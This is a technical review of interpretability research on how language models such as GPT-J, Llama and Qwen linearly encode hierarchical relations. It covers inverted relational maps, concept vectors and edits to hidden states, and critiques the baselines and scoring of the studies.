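If an LRE describes how the model gets from a subject to an answer, the inverse map should show how to change the subject's state to get a different answer. Suppose a researcher wants the model to place Cairo in Kenya. Let s and o be the state and output for Cairo, and s′ and o′ those for Nairobi. If the LRE holds for both cities, o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b, which leaves

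s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Adding this difference to the state for Cairo should make the model treat Cairo like Nairobi. Hernandez and colleagues left out the factor 1/β because larger edits worked better.

The difficulty is that W⁻¹ can greatly amplify small errors. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.01) multiplies the first number of a vector by 2 and the second by 0.01. These factors are its singular values. If two subjects differ by (1, 0), their outputs should differ by (2, 0), but because the model isn't exactly linear, the measured difference might be (2, 0.05). The inverse matrix halves the first number and multiplies the second by 100, which gives (1, 5). The error of 0.05 in the output becomes an error of 5 in the subject's state, five times the size of the real difference, so the edit points almost entirely in the wrong direction.

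A low-rank pseudo-inverse avoids this by inverting only the strong directions and setting the others to zero. In the example, the rank-1 version turns (2, 0.05) into (1, 0), which is correct. For a larger matrix, the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ separates the stretching from the rotations. Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, and U and V only rotate or reflect. The rank-k pseudo-inverse is

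W† = VₖΣₖ⁻¹Uₖᵀ,

where the subscript means that only the k largest singular values and their directions remain. If k is too small, the inverse loses real differences between subjects, and if it is too large, the errors return. In GPT-J, the success of the edits rose with the rank up to about 256 and then fell. The best rank was 91 for the relation between objects and categories and 115 for the one between cities and countries, out of a possible 4,096.

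Hernandez and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer became the model's top prediction. On average across the relations, 81% of edits succeeded. To set an upper limit, they replaced s entirely with the other subject's state s′. Their edits came close to this limit on the relations they plotted. Placing the new answer's output vector or unembedding vector in the subject's position did not have the same effect, so the edits did more than insert the answer into the prompt.

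Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. This may be partly because the researchers chose the layer and rank to maximise causality. The edit also depends only on the difference between two outputs, so an error in the constant b does not affect it. Across relations, the two scores had a correlation of 0.84.

### One direction per category

An LRE for "is in the country of" covers all countries at once. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used its inverse to get a separate direction for each one, which they called a linear relational concept (LRC). For France, they took the training prompts whose answer is France, applied the inverse map to each output o, and averaged:

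v = average of W†(o − b).

They then scaled v to length 1, which gave a vector in the space of the subjects' hidden states. To classify a city, they took the dot product of its hidden state with each country's vector and chose the country with the largest product. An LRC is therefore a linear classifier whose direction comes from the model's derivatives instead of a search for the boundary that best separates the labelled cities.

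Since the LRE was now only a step towards the direction, its output no longer had to be a state from which the model could predict a token. Chanin and colleagues could therefore take the object's vector from an earlier layer, which in Meta's Llama2-7b was layer 21 instead of the final layer 31. They could also average the vector over all the tokens of the object's name. The original LRE cannot distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton", because both names begin with the same token. The scaling to length 1 made β unnecessary in the LRE. They computed each LRE from 20 examples, spread as evenly as possible over the categories.

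The researchers removed relations in which every subject has its own answer, such as capitals, leaving 39 relations. They compared the LRC with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, and with the average of the hidden states in each category. They measured accuracy as the share of subjects assigned to the right category.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama2-7b | Causality, Llama2-7b | Accuracy, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J |
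|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LRC with final layer and first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average of hidden states | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These accuracies are not comparable with the faithfulness scores of Hernandez and colleagues, because an LRC chooses only among the categories in one relation, while a faithful LRE has to find the right token in the whole vocabulary.

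In Llama2-7b, almost all of the LRC's advantage in accuracy over the SVM comes from the two changes to the object's vector, since the version without them scores 0.74. The advantage also depends on the averaging method. The table gives each relation equal weight, however few facts the relation contains. When each fact counts equally, the LRC's lead shrinks to between 2 and 4 percentage points in Llama2-7b. It disappears in GPT-J, where the LRC was significantly better in one of five random splits of the data and significantly worse in another.

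The LRC's lead over the SVM in editing is more robust. Chanin and colleagues subtracted the old category's vector from the hidden state at the subject's last token and added the new category's, the same swap that Sakata and colleagues later made. They did this at every layer, because later tokens could otherwise draw on unedited states from earlier layers. When each fact counts equally, the LRC beat the SVM by 10 to 16 points in Llama2-7b and by 13 to 17 in GPT-J. An SVM finds whatever separates the groups, which the model may not use, so this result is expected if derivatives pick out the directions that matter to the later layers. But Chanin and colleagues' 0.78 is a weaker result than Hernandez and colleagues' 0.81, because they counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, while Hernandez and colleagues required it to be the top prediction.

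As with the full LRE, the inverse worked best at low rank. Accuracy and causality in Llama2-7b peaked at a rank of about 200, which discards over 95% of the directions in W.

One experiment suggests that a single affine map only roughly describes the model. If F were affine, every example would give the same W and b, but Chanin and colleagues, who computed each LRE from just one example, found that accuracy depended on which example they used. Accuracy was 0.31 when the example belonged to the same category as the direction they wanted, such as a French city for "located in France", and 0.69 when it belonged to a different category in the same relation. They do not know why, but they suspect that an example from another category keeps the direction from fitting one case too closely.

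The main limit of the 0.81 score is that every category in the test also appeared in training. Chanin and colleagues split the subjects of each category in half, with at least one in the training set, and they state that their method cannot produce a direction for a category without an example. The test therefore covers only new children of known parents. Even the BERT probe of Ravichander and colleagues did well under that condition, and its score fell sharply only when the parents were new too. The SVM had the same advantage, so the comparison with it is fair, but the score does not show whether the map works on parts of a hierarchy absent from training. Sakata and colleagues later applied the same formulas to whole hierarchies and tested them on held-out branches.

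## Recovering parents in five hierarchies

Sakata and colleagues treat each level of a hierarchy as a separate relation. They use one LRE for the step from cities to countries and another for the step from countries to regions such as Eastern Asia. They invert each LRE and compute a concept vector for every parent at that level, using the formulas of Chanin and colleagues. They call the collection linear hierarchical encoding (LHE). Their five domains need twelve LREs per model, not counting the step to the top of each tree, which has only one possible answer.

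Unlike Park and colleagues' study of unembedding vectors, LHE works in the middle layers and on names of any length, so it can cover people, companies and cities.

### The five trees

The table gives the size of each tree. The first number in each cell is the count left for Llama 3.1 8B after the filter described below, and the second is the count in the full data.

| Domain | Example, from child to top category | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
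|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia | 5 of 5 | 22 of 22 | 168 of 263 | 25,037 of 27,971 |
| Research topics | Information Retrieval and Search Behavior, Information Systems, Computer Science, Physical Sciences | 4 of 4 | 19 of 25 | 140 of 219 | 1,959 of 4,464 |
| Persons | Lionel Messi, soccer player, athlete | 6 of 6 | 33 of 35 | 202 of 224 | none |
| Organisations | Toyota, automotive company, company | 6 of 6 | 18 of 21 | 196 of 235 | none |
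| Organisms | dolphin, Cetacea, mammal | 6 of 6 | 48 of 87 | 389 of 461 | none |

The location tree combines the United Nations' scheme of regions and countries with places from an earlier data set by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. The organisms come from the data of Park and colleagues, rearranged into Linnaean classes and orders. The research topics come from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly work.

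For persons and organisations, Sakata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose entries and kept those that exist in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They avoided Wikidata's own categories because some have names that hardly anyone uses. GPT-5 also proposed the categories, according to *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念* (坂田, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), the same team's shorter study in Japanese from the month before. The Wikidata check confirms that an entry exists, but not that its category is a natural one. These two trees may suit language models unusually well because a language model generated them, and they also have the two highest scores.

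Every item has exactly one parent, which forces some debatable choices. For example, OpenAlex files computer science under the physical sciences. The readout for Llama 3.1 8B put it under the social sciences, which counted as an error, though a person who hadn't seen the catalogue might also have guessed wrong.

### Keeping only what the model knows

A readout can hardly recover a fact that the model never learned, so Sakata and colleagues showed each model five solved multiple-choice questions, asked it to choose a child's parent from five options, and kept only the links it got right. If the readout misses one of these links, the model can still identify the parent in some way that the readout does not capture.

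With five options, random guessing would still pass one question in five. For Llama 3.1 8B, 44% of the lowest-level research topics passed. That is about the rate expected if the model could identify the parents of 30% of the topics and guessed the rest at random, in which case nearly a third of the topics that passed would be lucky guesses. The same calculation gives about 3% for the lowest-level places. Some of the gap between the location and topic scores may therefore reflect which parents the model has learned, rather than how it encodes them.

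The scores also cover only the links that passed the filter. The accuracy of 0.52 on research topics therefore excludes more than half of the topics at the lowest level.

### What is unseen in the held-out test

Sakata and colleagues divided each tree just below its top. In the location tree, they fitted the maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

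The researchers computed each map, consisting of a matrix W and a constant b, from the derivatives at eight links. For Llama 3.1 8B, the child's vector s was the hidden state after layer 12 at the last token of the child's name, and the parent's vector o was the average hidden state after layer 21 over the tokens of the parent's name. They repeated the procedure with five random draws of links and averaged the scores.

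The concept vector for "part of Japan" is then the average of W†(o − b) over the examples whose parent is Japan, scaled to length 1. The training branches (Europe, the Americas and Oceania) supply W and b but contain no examples whose parent is Japan, so the vectors o must come from other prompts. Sakata and colleagues do not say which ones. *Advanced usage*, a documentation page for a Python library that computes LRCs, shows how to do this by applying an already inverted map to a separate set of prompts.

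The choice could matter if the vector for Japan came from prompts that pair Japan with the same cities that the test then scores. The model processes "Osaka" before "Japan" in such a prompt, so o may carry some trace of Osaka into the vector that is later tested on Osaka. For a country with a hundred cities, one city would barely change the average, but the effect could be noticeable for occupations, which have only about six persons each in Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts with different children, or with no child, would avoid the problem.

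Whatever the prompts were, W and b come from links that contain neither the child, nor the parent, nor anything else in their branch. The parent is new only to the map. If the parent is Japan, for example, the model learned about it in training and has already answered test questions about it correctly. Someone also has to supply the name "Japan" and run it through the model, so LHE could not discover on its own that Osaka belongs to a category it has no name for.

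Even with those conditions, the test is demanding. The matrix is fitted to eight links, such as Lyon to France, and its inverse must then turn the model's vector for Japan into a direction that picks out Japanese cities. The map cannot have memorised Japan's cities, because no fitting step used them.

The prompt helps the readout somewhat, because five solved examples come before the child's name in both fitting and evaluation. The child's hidden state can therefore already reflect what sort of answer the task requires. Chanin and colleagues were stricter, using solved examples for fitting but not for testing.

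### Accuracy in four models

LHE classifies a child the same way an LRC does. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over the levels of each tree. The first two rows are the baselines that Chanin and colleagues used.

| Model and method | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of hidden states | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
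| Llama 3.1 8B, SVM | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LHE | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LHE | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 8B, LHE | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B, LHE | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B, LHE, sentence prompt | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, LHE beat the SVM by 13 to 26 points. 坂田 and colleagues had found similar results on Llama 3 8B, with accuracies of 0.68 for locations, 0.91 for persons, 0.91 for organisations and 0.69 for organisms.

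Judging by the first six rows, hierarchies are most readable in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which averages 84% over the five domains, and least readable in the largest, Qwen3 14B, which averages 74%. The filter gives each model a different set of links, but Llama also came first when Sakata and colleagues scored all four models on the links that all of them had passed, so the different tests don't explain its lead.

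The main prompt is a multiple-choice question, so the model sees the correct parent in a list of options before it answers. In a second version, the researchers used plain sentences such as "Osaka is part of Japan" or "Toyota is an automotive company", again with five examples but no options. Qwen3 14B then averaged 84%, one point above Llama 3.2 3B. Its low scores in the main test therefore reflect that prompt more than the model's size. The second version also shows that LHE can work when the parent's name is not already in the prompt.

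The results can also vary widely depending on which eight links are drawn for fitting. For Qwen3 14B with the main prompt, the standard deviation over the five draws was 12 points for persons and 8 for organisations. On organisations, the SVM scored 0.84 and LHE scored 0.85, so neither has a real lead there.

The researchers chose the layers and the rank of the inverse that gave the best average of accuracy and success in editing predictions. They do not mention using separate links for this search. If they used the test links, the scores are too high, but only somewhat, because a handful of settings cannot store the parents of thousands of cities.

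### How fair the baselines are

An SVM cannot predict a category for which it has no labelled children. Sakata and colleagues therefore added some of the test data to its training set, which they note favours the SVM. LHE still outperformed the SVM in every domain in all four models with the main prompt.

The SVM's advantage may have been small, however. In Llama 3.1 8B, persons, organisations and organisms average between 6 and 11 children per parent at the lowest level, and the SVM saw only part of the test set, so it had few labelled examples for finding a boundary in 4,096 dimensions. Locations have more, about 150 per country, and LHE's lead is smallest there. Sakata and colleagues do not say how much of the test data the SVM saw, or whether they still scored it on those items.

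Unlike the SVM, LHE used the model's own vector for the parent's name. For Japan, the SVM had a few labelled Japanese cities, while LHE had the vector for "Japan" and a map learned elsewhere. The name and map were more useful than the labelled cities, which helps anyone who wants category vectors without collecting examples. The comparison doesn't show how much of LHE's advantage came from the map and how much from the name.

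A baseline without a map would show directly what the eight links contribute to LHE. One could take the hidden state of "Japan" from layer 12 and check whether Osaka's hidden state has a larger dot product with it than with the states of "China" or "India". Hernandez and colleagues included such a baseline in their study of LREs, and it did worse than the LRE.

### From Cairo to Africa in three readings

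For Cairo, the readout correctly gives Egypt, then Northern Africa, then Africa. The data consist of links between neighbouring levels, and each link starts from its own child, so the chain does not come from a single vector. The researchers first compare the hidden state for "Cairo" with the vectors for countries. They then compare the hidden state for "Egypt" with the vectors for regions, and the hidden state for "Northern Africa" with the vectors for continents.

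This explains the odd result for Leping, a city in China, whose chain reads India, Eastern Asia, Asia. The first step wrongly gave India as Leping's parent, but the second started from China, the true parent, and correctly placed it in Eastern Asia. The error could not spread upwards because no later step used Leping or the first step's answer.

Two correct answers out of three for Leping are therefore no evidence that the model places Leping itself in Eastern Asia. Its hidden state may well encode the region better than the country, just as people often know the region of a town they have barely heard of better than its country. Testing this would require a map directly from cities to regions, which LHE as defined does not have. For the same reason, the results do not show that Africa can be read from the vector for Cairo.

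Errors occur at either end of a chain. The readout correctly places dolphins in the order Cetacea but then places Cetacea among the fish. It classifies The New York Times Company as a consumer goods company when the tree lists it as a media company, though it gets the top category, company, right.

The average accuracy per link does not determine how many chains are correct from bottom to top. Suppose the three links in the location chains had accuracies of 0.44, 0.70 and 0.90, which average 0.68. If errors at each link were independent, about 28% of the chains would be fully correct (0.44 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.28). The share would be 44% if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and 4% if they overlapped as little as possible.

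A chain of n links with average accuracy a is fully correct between max(0, 1 − n(1 − a)) and a of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives the following ranges.

| Domain | Links in a chain | Average accuracy per link | Possible share of fully correct chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 3 | 0.68 | 4% to 68% |
| Research topics | 3 | 0.52 | 0% to 52% |
| Persons | 2 | 0.89 | 78% to 89% |
| Organisations | 2 | 0.93 | 86% to 93% |
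| Organisms | 2 | 0.72 | 44% to 72% |

Even these ranges assume that every category has the same number of items below it. China has far more cities than Bhutan, yet each country counts once in the score for the step from countries to regions. A readout that gets nine of ten countries right has 90% accuracy on that step, but if the tenth country contains half of the cities, half of all the chains are wrong. The mistake about Cetacea has a similar but smaller effect, since it is one error at its level but makes the chain wrong for every whale and dolphin in the data.

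### Easy answers near the top

The higher a step is in the tree, the fewer parents there are to choose from. A random guess among all five continents is right 20% of the time, but it is right half of the time if the only candidates are the held-out continents, Asia and Africa. Sakata and colleagues do not state whether the candidates include parents from the training branches.

The averages in the tables do not correct for guessing. The usual correction is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 0.60 corrects to 0.20 with two candidates but stays close to 0.60 with a hundred. Sakata and colleagues correct for chance when they break the results down by depth, but publish those scores as a chart without numerical values. The location average of 0.68 is far above chance, since guessing would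 score roughly 0.08 if all parents are candidates and 0.20 if only those from Asia and Africa are.

Names are a bigger problem than the number of candidates. The United Nations scheme divides Asia and Africa into ten regions, such as "Eastern Asia" and "Northern Africa". All ten names end with the name of the continent, and the readout uses the last token of the name. A program with no knowledge of geography could therefore assign all ten correctly by comparing the spelling of the child with the spelling of each candidate.

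These ten regions account for a third of the location score, as much as the thousands of cities at the bottom. The organisation score has the same weakness, since "automotive company" and "media company" both belong under "company". 坂田 and colleagues found that accuracy on the top steps stayed high even with a map fitted at another depth. This could be because those steps are easy or because maps carry over from one depth to another.

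Even if the top step was perfect in every domain and owed everything to spelling, the averages imply minimum scores for the lower steps. For locations, the three steps average 0.68, so they sum to 2.04. Since no step can score above 1, the lower two must sum to at least 1.04, an average of 0.52. The same reasoning gives minimums of 0.86 for assigning organisations to their 18 types, 0.78 for assigning persons to 33 occupations, 0.44 for assigning organisms to 48 orders or similar groups, and an average of 0.28 for the lower two steps of the research topics.

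Half of these lower bounds are high enough to support the main result even without the top steps. Recovering the occupations of held-out people at least 78% of the time, among a dozen or more candidates, is impressive for a map fitted without any of those occupations. The evidence on research topics is much weaker.

### Parent or close associate

Lexical memorisation cannot explain LHE's scores, because all the candidates are parents at the same level and a preference for typical parents would not help to choose between them. LHE also cannot fit an arbitrary grouping the way a trained probe can, because it does not adjust its weights to the labels.

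Association is harder to rule out. Osaka's vector may match Japan's because the two appear in the same sort of text, but sushi and the yen also appear in such text, and neither is a place in Japan. The wrong candidates in the test are other countries, which are less associated with Osaka, so the parent is nearly always the strongest associate too. The confusion of Cetacea with fish is what one would expect if the readout relies partly on association, because, biology aside, whales have more in common with fish than with most mammals. Accuracy also remains fairly high for many pairs of domains when the map comes from one and the test from the other, which is puzzling if the map has to encode what is specific to each.

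Sakata and colleagues do not report a test with a shuffled hierarchy, which would help to settle this. They could have paired every child with a wrong parent, as in "Osaka is part of France", and then fitted the maps and formed the concept vectors from these false links. If the resulting vectors recovered the true parents about as well as before, most of the accuracy would have come from the parent's name and little from the link between child and parent. If accuracy fell sharply, the case for a parent-child map would be much stronger.

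Adding associated words to the list of candidates would be another useful test. A readout of part-of relations should rank "Japan" above "yen" for Osaka, and "Egypt" above "pyramids" for Cairo.

Earlier work gives some reason to ask for such controls. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* reports that patterns researchers had taken as signs of hierarchy also appear almost everywhere else, including among concepts with no hierarchy between them.

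### How many dimensions the readout needs

As in the earlier work on LREs, the inverse map needs a low rank to be useful. When Sakata and colleagues varied the rank, the scores averaged over the domains peaked at ranks of around 150 to 250. The best ranks were 128 for Llama 3.2 3B, 160 for Llama 3.1 8B, 192 for Qwen3 8B and 256 for Qwen3 14B. Each is between 4% and 5% of the number of dimensions in the model's hidden state.

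They conclude that hierarchical information sits in a fairly small subspace. A subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. At rank 160, all the concept vectors for one step of a tree lie in a 160-dimensional subspace, so the information LHE can read to distinguish one parent from another spans at most 160 dimensions.

The sweep measures how many directions of W the researchers can invert before errors in the weak ones overwhelm the signal. This depends on both the model and how precisely eight examples determine W. The rank is not the number of dimensions the categories occupy. The six top categories of the organism tree have six concept vectors, which span at most six dimensions whatever the rank, and the vectors for the 33 occupations span at most 33.

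A low rank seems to be a general feature of inverted LREs in models of this size, not just those for hierarchical relations. Chanin et al. and Hernandez et al. found peaks at similar ranks for mixtures of relations, most of which were not hierarchical.

### Clusters by branch and by depth

Sakata and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the concept vectors along the two directions in which the vectors vary most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors grouped by branch, with those for parents in Africa in one cluster and those for parents in Asia in another. When they repeated the analysis within a single branch, the first two directions mostly separated the levels, such as countries from regions. They found similar patterns in the other domains.

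The clusters by branch are consistent with the accuracy results. LHE's map treats Egypt and Nigeria as two separate answers, and no step pulls their vectors together, so their closeness probably reflects the model's own vectors for the two names. That closeness may not necessarily reflect the tree, since countries on the same continent also share a climate, neighbours and news stories.

The separation by depth is weaker evidence, because a different map produces the vectors at each level. Suppose two levels have maps with the same inverse W† but different constants, b₁ and b₂. Before scaling, a parent vector o yields the concept vector W†(o − b₁) under the first map and W†(o − b₂) under the second. The second map therefore shifts every vector at its level by W†(b₁ − b₂) relative to the first, and PCA easily detects such a constant shift. The two levels would form separate clusters even if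 the model represented countries and regions in the same way. In LHE the inverses also differ, which is another reason the levels would separate.

Fitting a single map on links from all levels and using it for every parent would remove this effect. If countries and regions still separated, the difference would have to come from the model.

### Comparing the shapes of the trees

The pictures for persons and places looked alike, and Sakata and colleagues wanted to measure how similar they were. Most measures of similarity between two sets of vectors require matching the items in one set to those in the other, but no occupation corresponds to a place such as Egypt. The team therefore used persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points regardless of what the points represent.

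The method places a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls meet, clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. A persistence diagram records the radii at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears. The researchers compared diagrams using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one diagram into the other.

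For comparison, the researchers used random vectors and the model's vectors for nouns drawn at random from four collections of ordinary text: programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and the Brown Corpus, a sample of American English from the 1960s. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 1.88 between two of the five hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a text collection. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the hierarchies share a common shape.

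The researchers processed the two kinds of vectors differently, though. For the hierarchies, they used concept vectors, which have been passed through a low-rank inverse, averaged over examples and scaled to length 1. For the nouns, they used hidden states taken directly from the layer. They set the number of noun vectors to the median size of the hierarchical sets but describe no other step to make the sets comparable.

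Persistence diagrams are sensitive to scale, so the difference in length alone could produce the gap. For example, balls growing around three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 merge at radii of 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the positions by ten keeps the shape the same but moves the mergers to 5 and 10. If the points are instead evenly spaced at 0, 1.5 and 3, both mergers happen at 0.75. This diagram is much closer to the original than the enlarged copy's diagram is, even though the evenly spaced points have a different shape.

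Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, while the distance between hidden states has no such limit. In the charts covering all four models, Sakata and colleagues plot the logarithm of 1 plus the distance. If the two averages are on the same scale, they correspond to distances of about 6 and 129, and a gap that wide seems to reflect a difference in the size of the vectors more than in the arrangement of concepts.

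Even with equal processing, the comparison would not test whether the vectors reflect the tree. A persistence diagram contains no labels, so swapping the names "Egypt" and "Mongolia", or shuffling all the names, would not change it. Two domains can have similar diagrams even if neither places children near their parents. A fairer control would apply the same inversion, averaging and scaling to relations with no levels, such as the one between athletes and their sports. If their concept vectors gave diagrams just as close to those of the five trees, the similarity would come from the method.

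## Changing the parent a model predicts

Sakata and colleagues can read "Japan" from the hidden state for Osaka, but the model may use other information when it completes "Osaka is part of". Computing the directions from derivatives makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Llama 3.1 8B, those derivatives run only from layer 12 to layer 21, and about ten more layers follow before the output. Sakata and colleagues therefore also edited the hidden states and checked whether the predictions changed.

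### Why an edit can fail

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of an edit into three factors. Suppose an edit raises the model's score for token y by a small amount d(y). The probability p(y) then changes by about p(y) × (d(y) − d̄), where d̄ is the average of d over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Let r be 1 for the tokens that express a concept and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and d, so

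change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(d) × σ(r) × corr(r, d),

where σ is the standard deviation, again weighted by the current probabilities.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the edit changes the scores overall. The second, responsiveness, depends only on how likely the concept already is. If the parent is a single token with probability p, responsiveness equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 1%. The third, alignment, measures whether the edit favours the right tokens.

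In tests on 50 concepts in four models, low capacity cut the effect of an edit by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. With low alignment, an edit could make the concept less likely. The output of Llama 3.1 8B was sensitive to only about 47 of the 4,096 dimensions, and these varied with the text. Linear probes often missed these dimensions. The directions that probes found had 38% more capacity than random directions, while the difference between the average states of texts with and without the concept had 90% more than random directions.

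### What counts as a successful edit

To move Paris from France to Germany, Sakata and colleagues change the hidden state h at the last token of "Paris" to

h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France),

where the two v's are LHE's concept vectors, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and β sets the size of the edit. They do this at every layer. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

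If both names are single tokens, making Germany more likely than France requires an edit that raises Germany's score relative to France's by more than log(p_France / p_Germany), using the probabilities before the edit. If France starts at 90%, the required rise is about 4.5 when Germany starts at 1% and about 9.1 when Germany starts at 0.01%. The same edit can therefore work for one new parent and fail for another that started with a lower probability.

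An edit that only suppressed "France" would meet the criterion, even if the model then predicted "Europe" rather than "Germany". Hernandez and colleagues had required the new answer to be the top prediction.

Another complication is that Sakata and colleagues score a name with several tokens by its least probable token. Suppose the old parent is one token with a probability of 0.3, and the new parent is two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The new parent scores higher, 0.5 to 0.3, although the model would produce its full name only 25% of the time.

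Editing every layer also makes it hard to tell where the model uses the direction. A transformer layer adds its result to the state it receives, so the edits accumulate, and the total change can be many times larger than a single edit. Success therefore shows that the model responds to repeated edits along the direction, but not that it normally uses that direction at layer 12, where LHE measured it, to predict the parent. Sakata and colleagues don't measure what else the edits change, and their table of settings gives the layers and ranks but not β.

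The test also covers only one link at a time. One successful edit made the model predict Japan instead of India as the parent of the city of Silvassa. If the model used a connected hierarchy, it should then also place Silvassa in Eastern Asia, but the score doesn't depend on whether it does.

### How often the edits work

The table gives causality, which is the share of edits that succeed, averaged over the levels of each tree. The two prompts are the multiple-choice question and the plain sentences from the accuracy tests.

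| Model, prompt and method | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice, average of hidden states | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice, SVM | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice, LHE | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentence, LHE | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
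| Qwen3 14B, multiple choice, LHE | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 14B, sentence, average of hidden states | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 14B, sentence, SVM | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 14B, sentence, LHE | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, LHE beat both baselines in every domain. Sakata and colleagues don't compare it with random directions, but the averages of hidden states rarely succeeded in domains other than locations, so an arbitrary change to the hidden states probably isn't enough to change the predicted parent.

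The effects of individual edits are hard to predict. After one edit, the model called the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player. Another edit should have made it call LeBron James a tennis player, but it still called him a basketball player. Perhaps the model's original prediction was more confident for James, but two examples aren't enough to tell.

The prompt strongly affects how often edits succeed. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice question with plain sentences, LHE's average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 75% to 79%, but the average success rate of its edits rose from 56% to 80%. The multiple-choice prompt includes an instruction to copy one of the listed options exactly. If the new parent isn't on the list, the edit has to overcome both this instruction and the original fact. After a plain sentence opening such as "Paris is part of", any country can come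 next, so the new parent probably starts with a higher probability.

Edits to Qwen3 14B succeeded only 35% of the time with the multiple-choice prompt, and Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear. But linear edits worked 62% of the time with plain sentences, though this was still the lowest rate of the four models. For locations and organisms, simple averages of hidden states did even better than LHE. Adding a fixed vector is a linear edit however the vector was found, so Qwen3 14B does have linear directions that change its predictions, though LHE doesn't always find the best ones.

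### The best readout is not the best edit

In Qwen3 14B with the sentence prompt, the SVM read parents more accurately than the averages in all five domains, but the averages were better for editing in all five. In Llama 3.1 8B, the SVM was better at both.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this kind of reversal with two simpler concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They started from the mean difference Δμ, the step from the average state without the concept to the average state with it. Swapping one category's average for another's, as in the baseline of Sakata and colleagues, is nearly the same edit. They then computed a range of directions

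w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ describes how states vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number they can choose. A very large λ gives the mean difference. A small one gives a direction that avoids dimensions with a lot of irrelevant variation, which helps a probe to separate the groups.

For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for editing was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The researchers compared directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each edit changed predictions on unrelated text, so no direction could appear better just because it disrupted the model more.

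An edit along the "African" probe direction also made Alexandria less coastal for the same reason. A good probe direction corrects for irrelevant variation, so an edit along it changes that variation too. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good edit, even when the model uses the information.

### Maps from another domain

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a map fitted on one domain works on another, for example whether a map fitted on people and their occupations can compute the concept vectors for countries. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains. But causality fell sharply when the two domains differed, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked.

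坂田 and colleagues had found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, and they also tried maps from a different depth of the same tree. A map for the step from countries to regions, for instance, produced weaker edits when applied to the step from cities to countries. They concluded that the model uses separate subspaces for different depths and domains rather than one universal axis for hierarchy.

To compare the subspaces directly, both studies took the r strongest input directions of each map W, meaning the directions in the child's hidden state that affect the map's output most. If the columns of V_A and V_B contain these directions for two maps, the overlap is

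(1/r) × ‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖²,

where the last part is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random subspaces with 160 of 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.04. The measured overlap was consistently lower between domains than within one.

Sakata and colleagues infer that domains share some of the cues for reading out a parent, but that the model predicts parents using features specific to each domain. Several other explanations would also fit their results.

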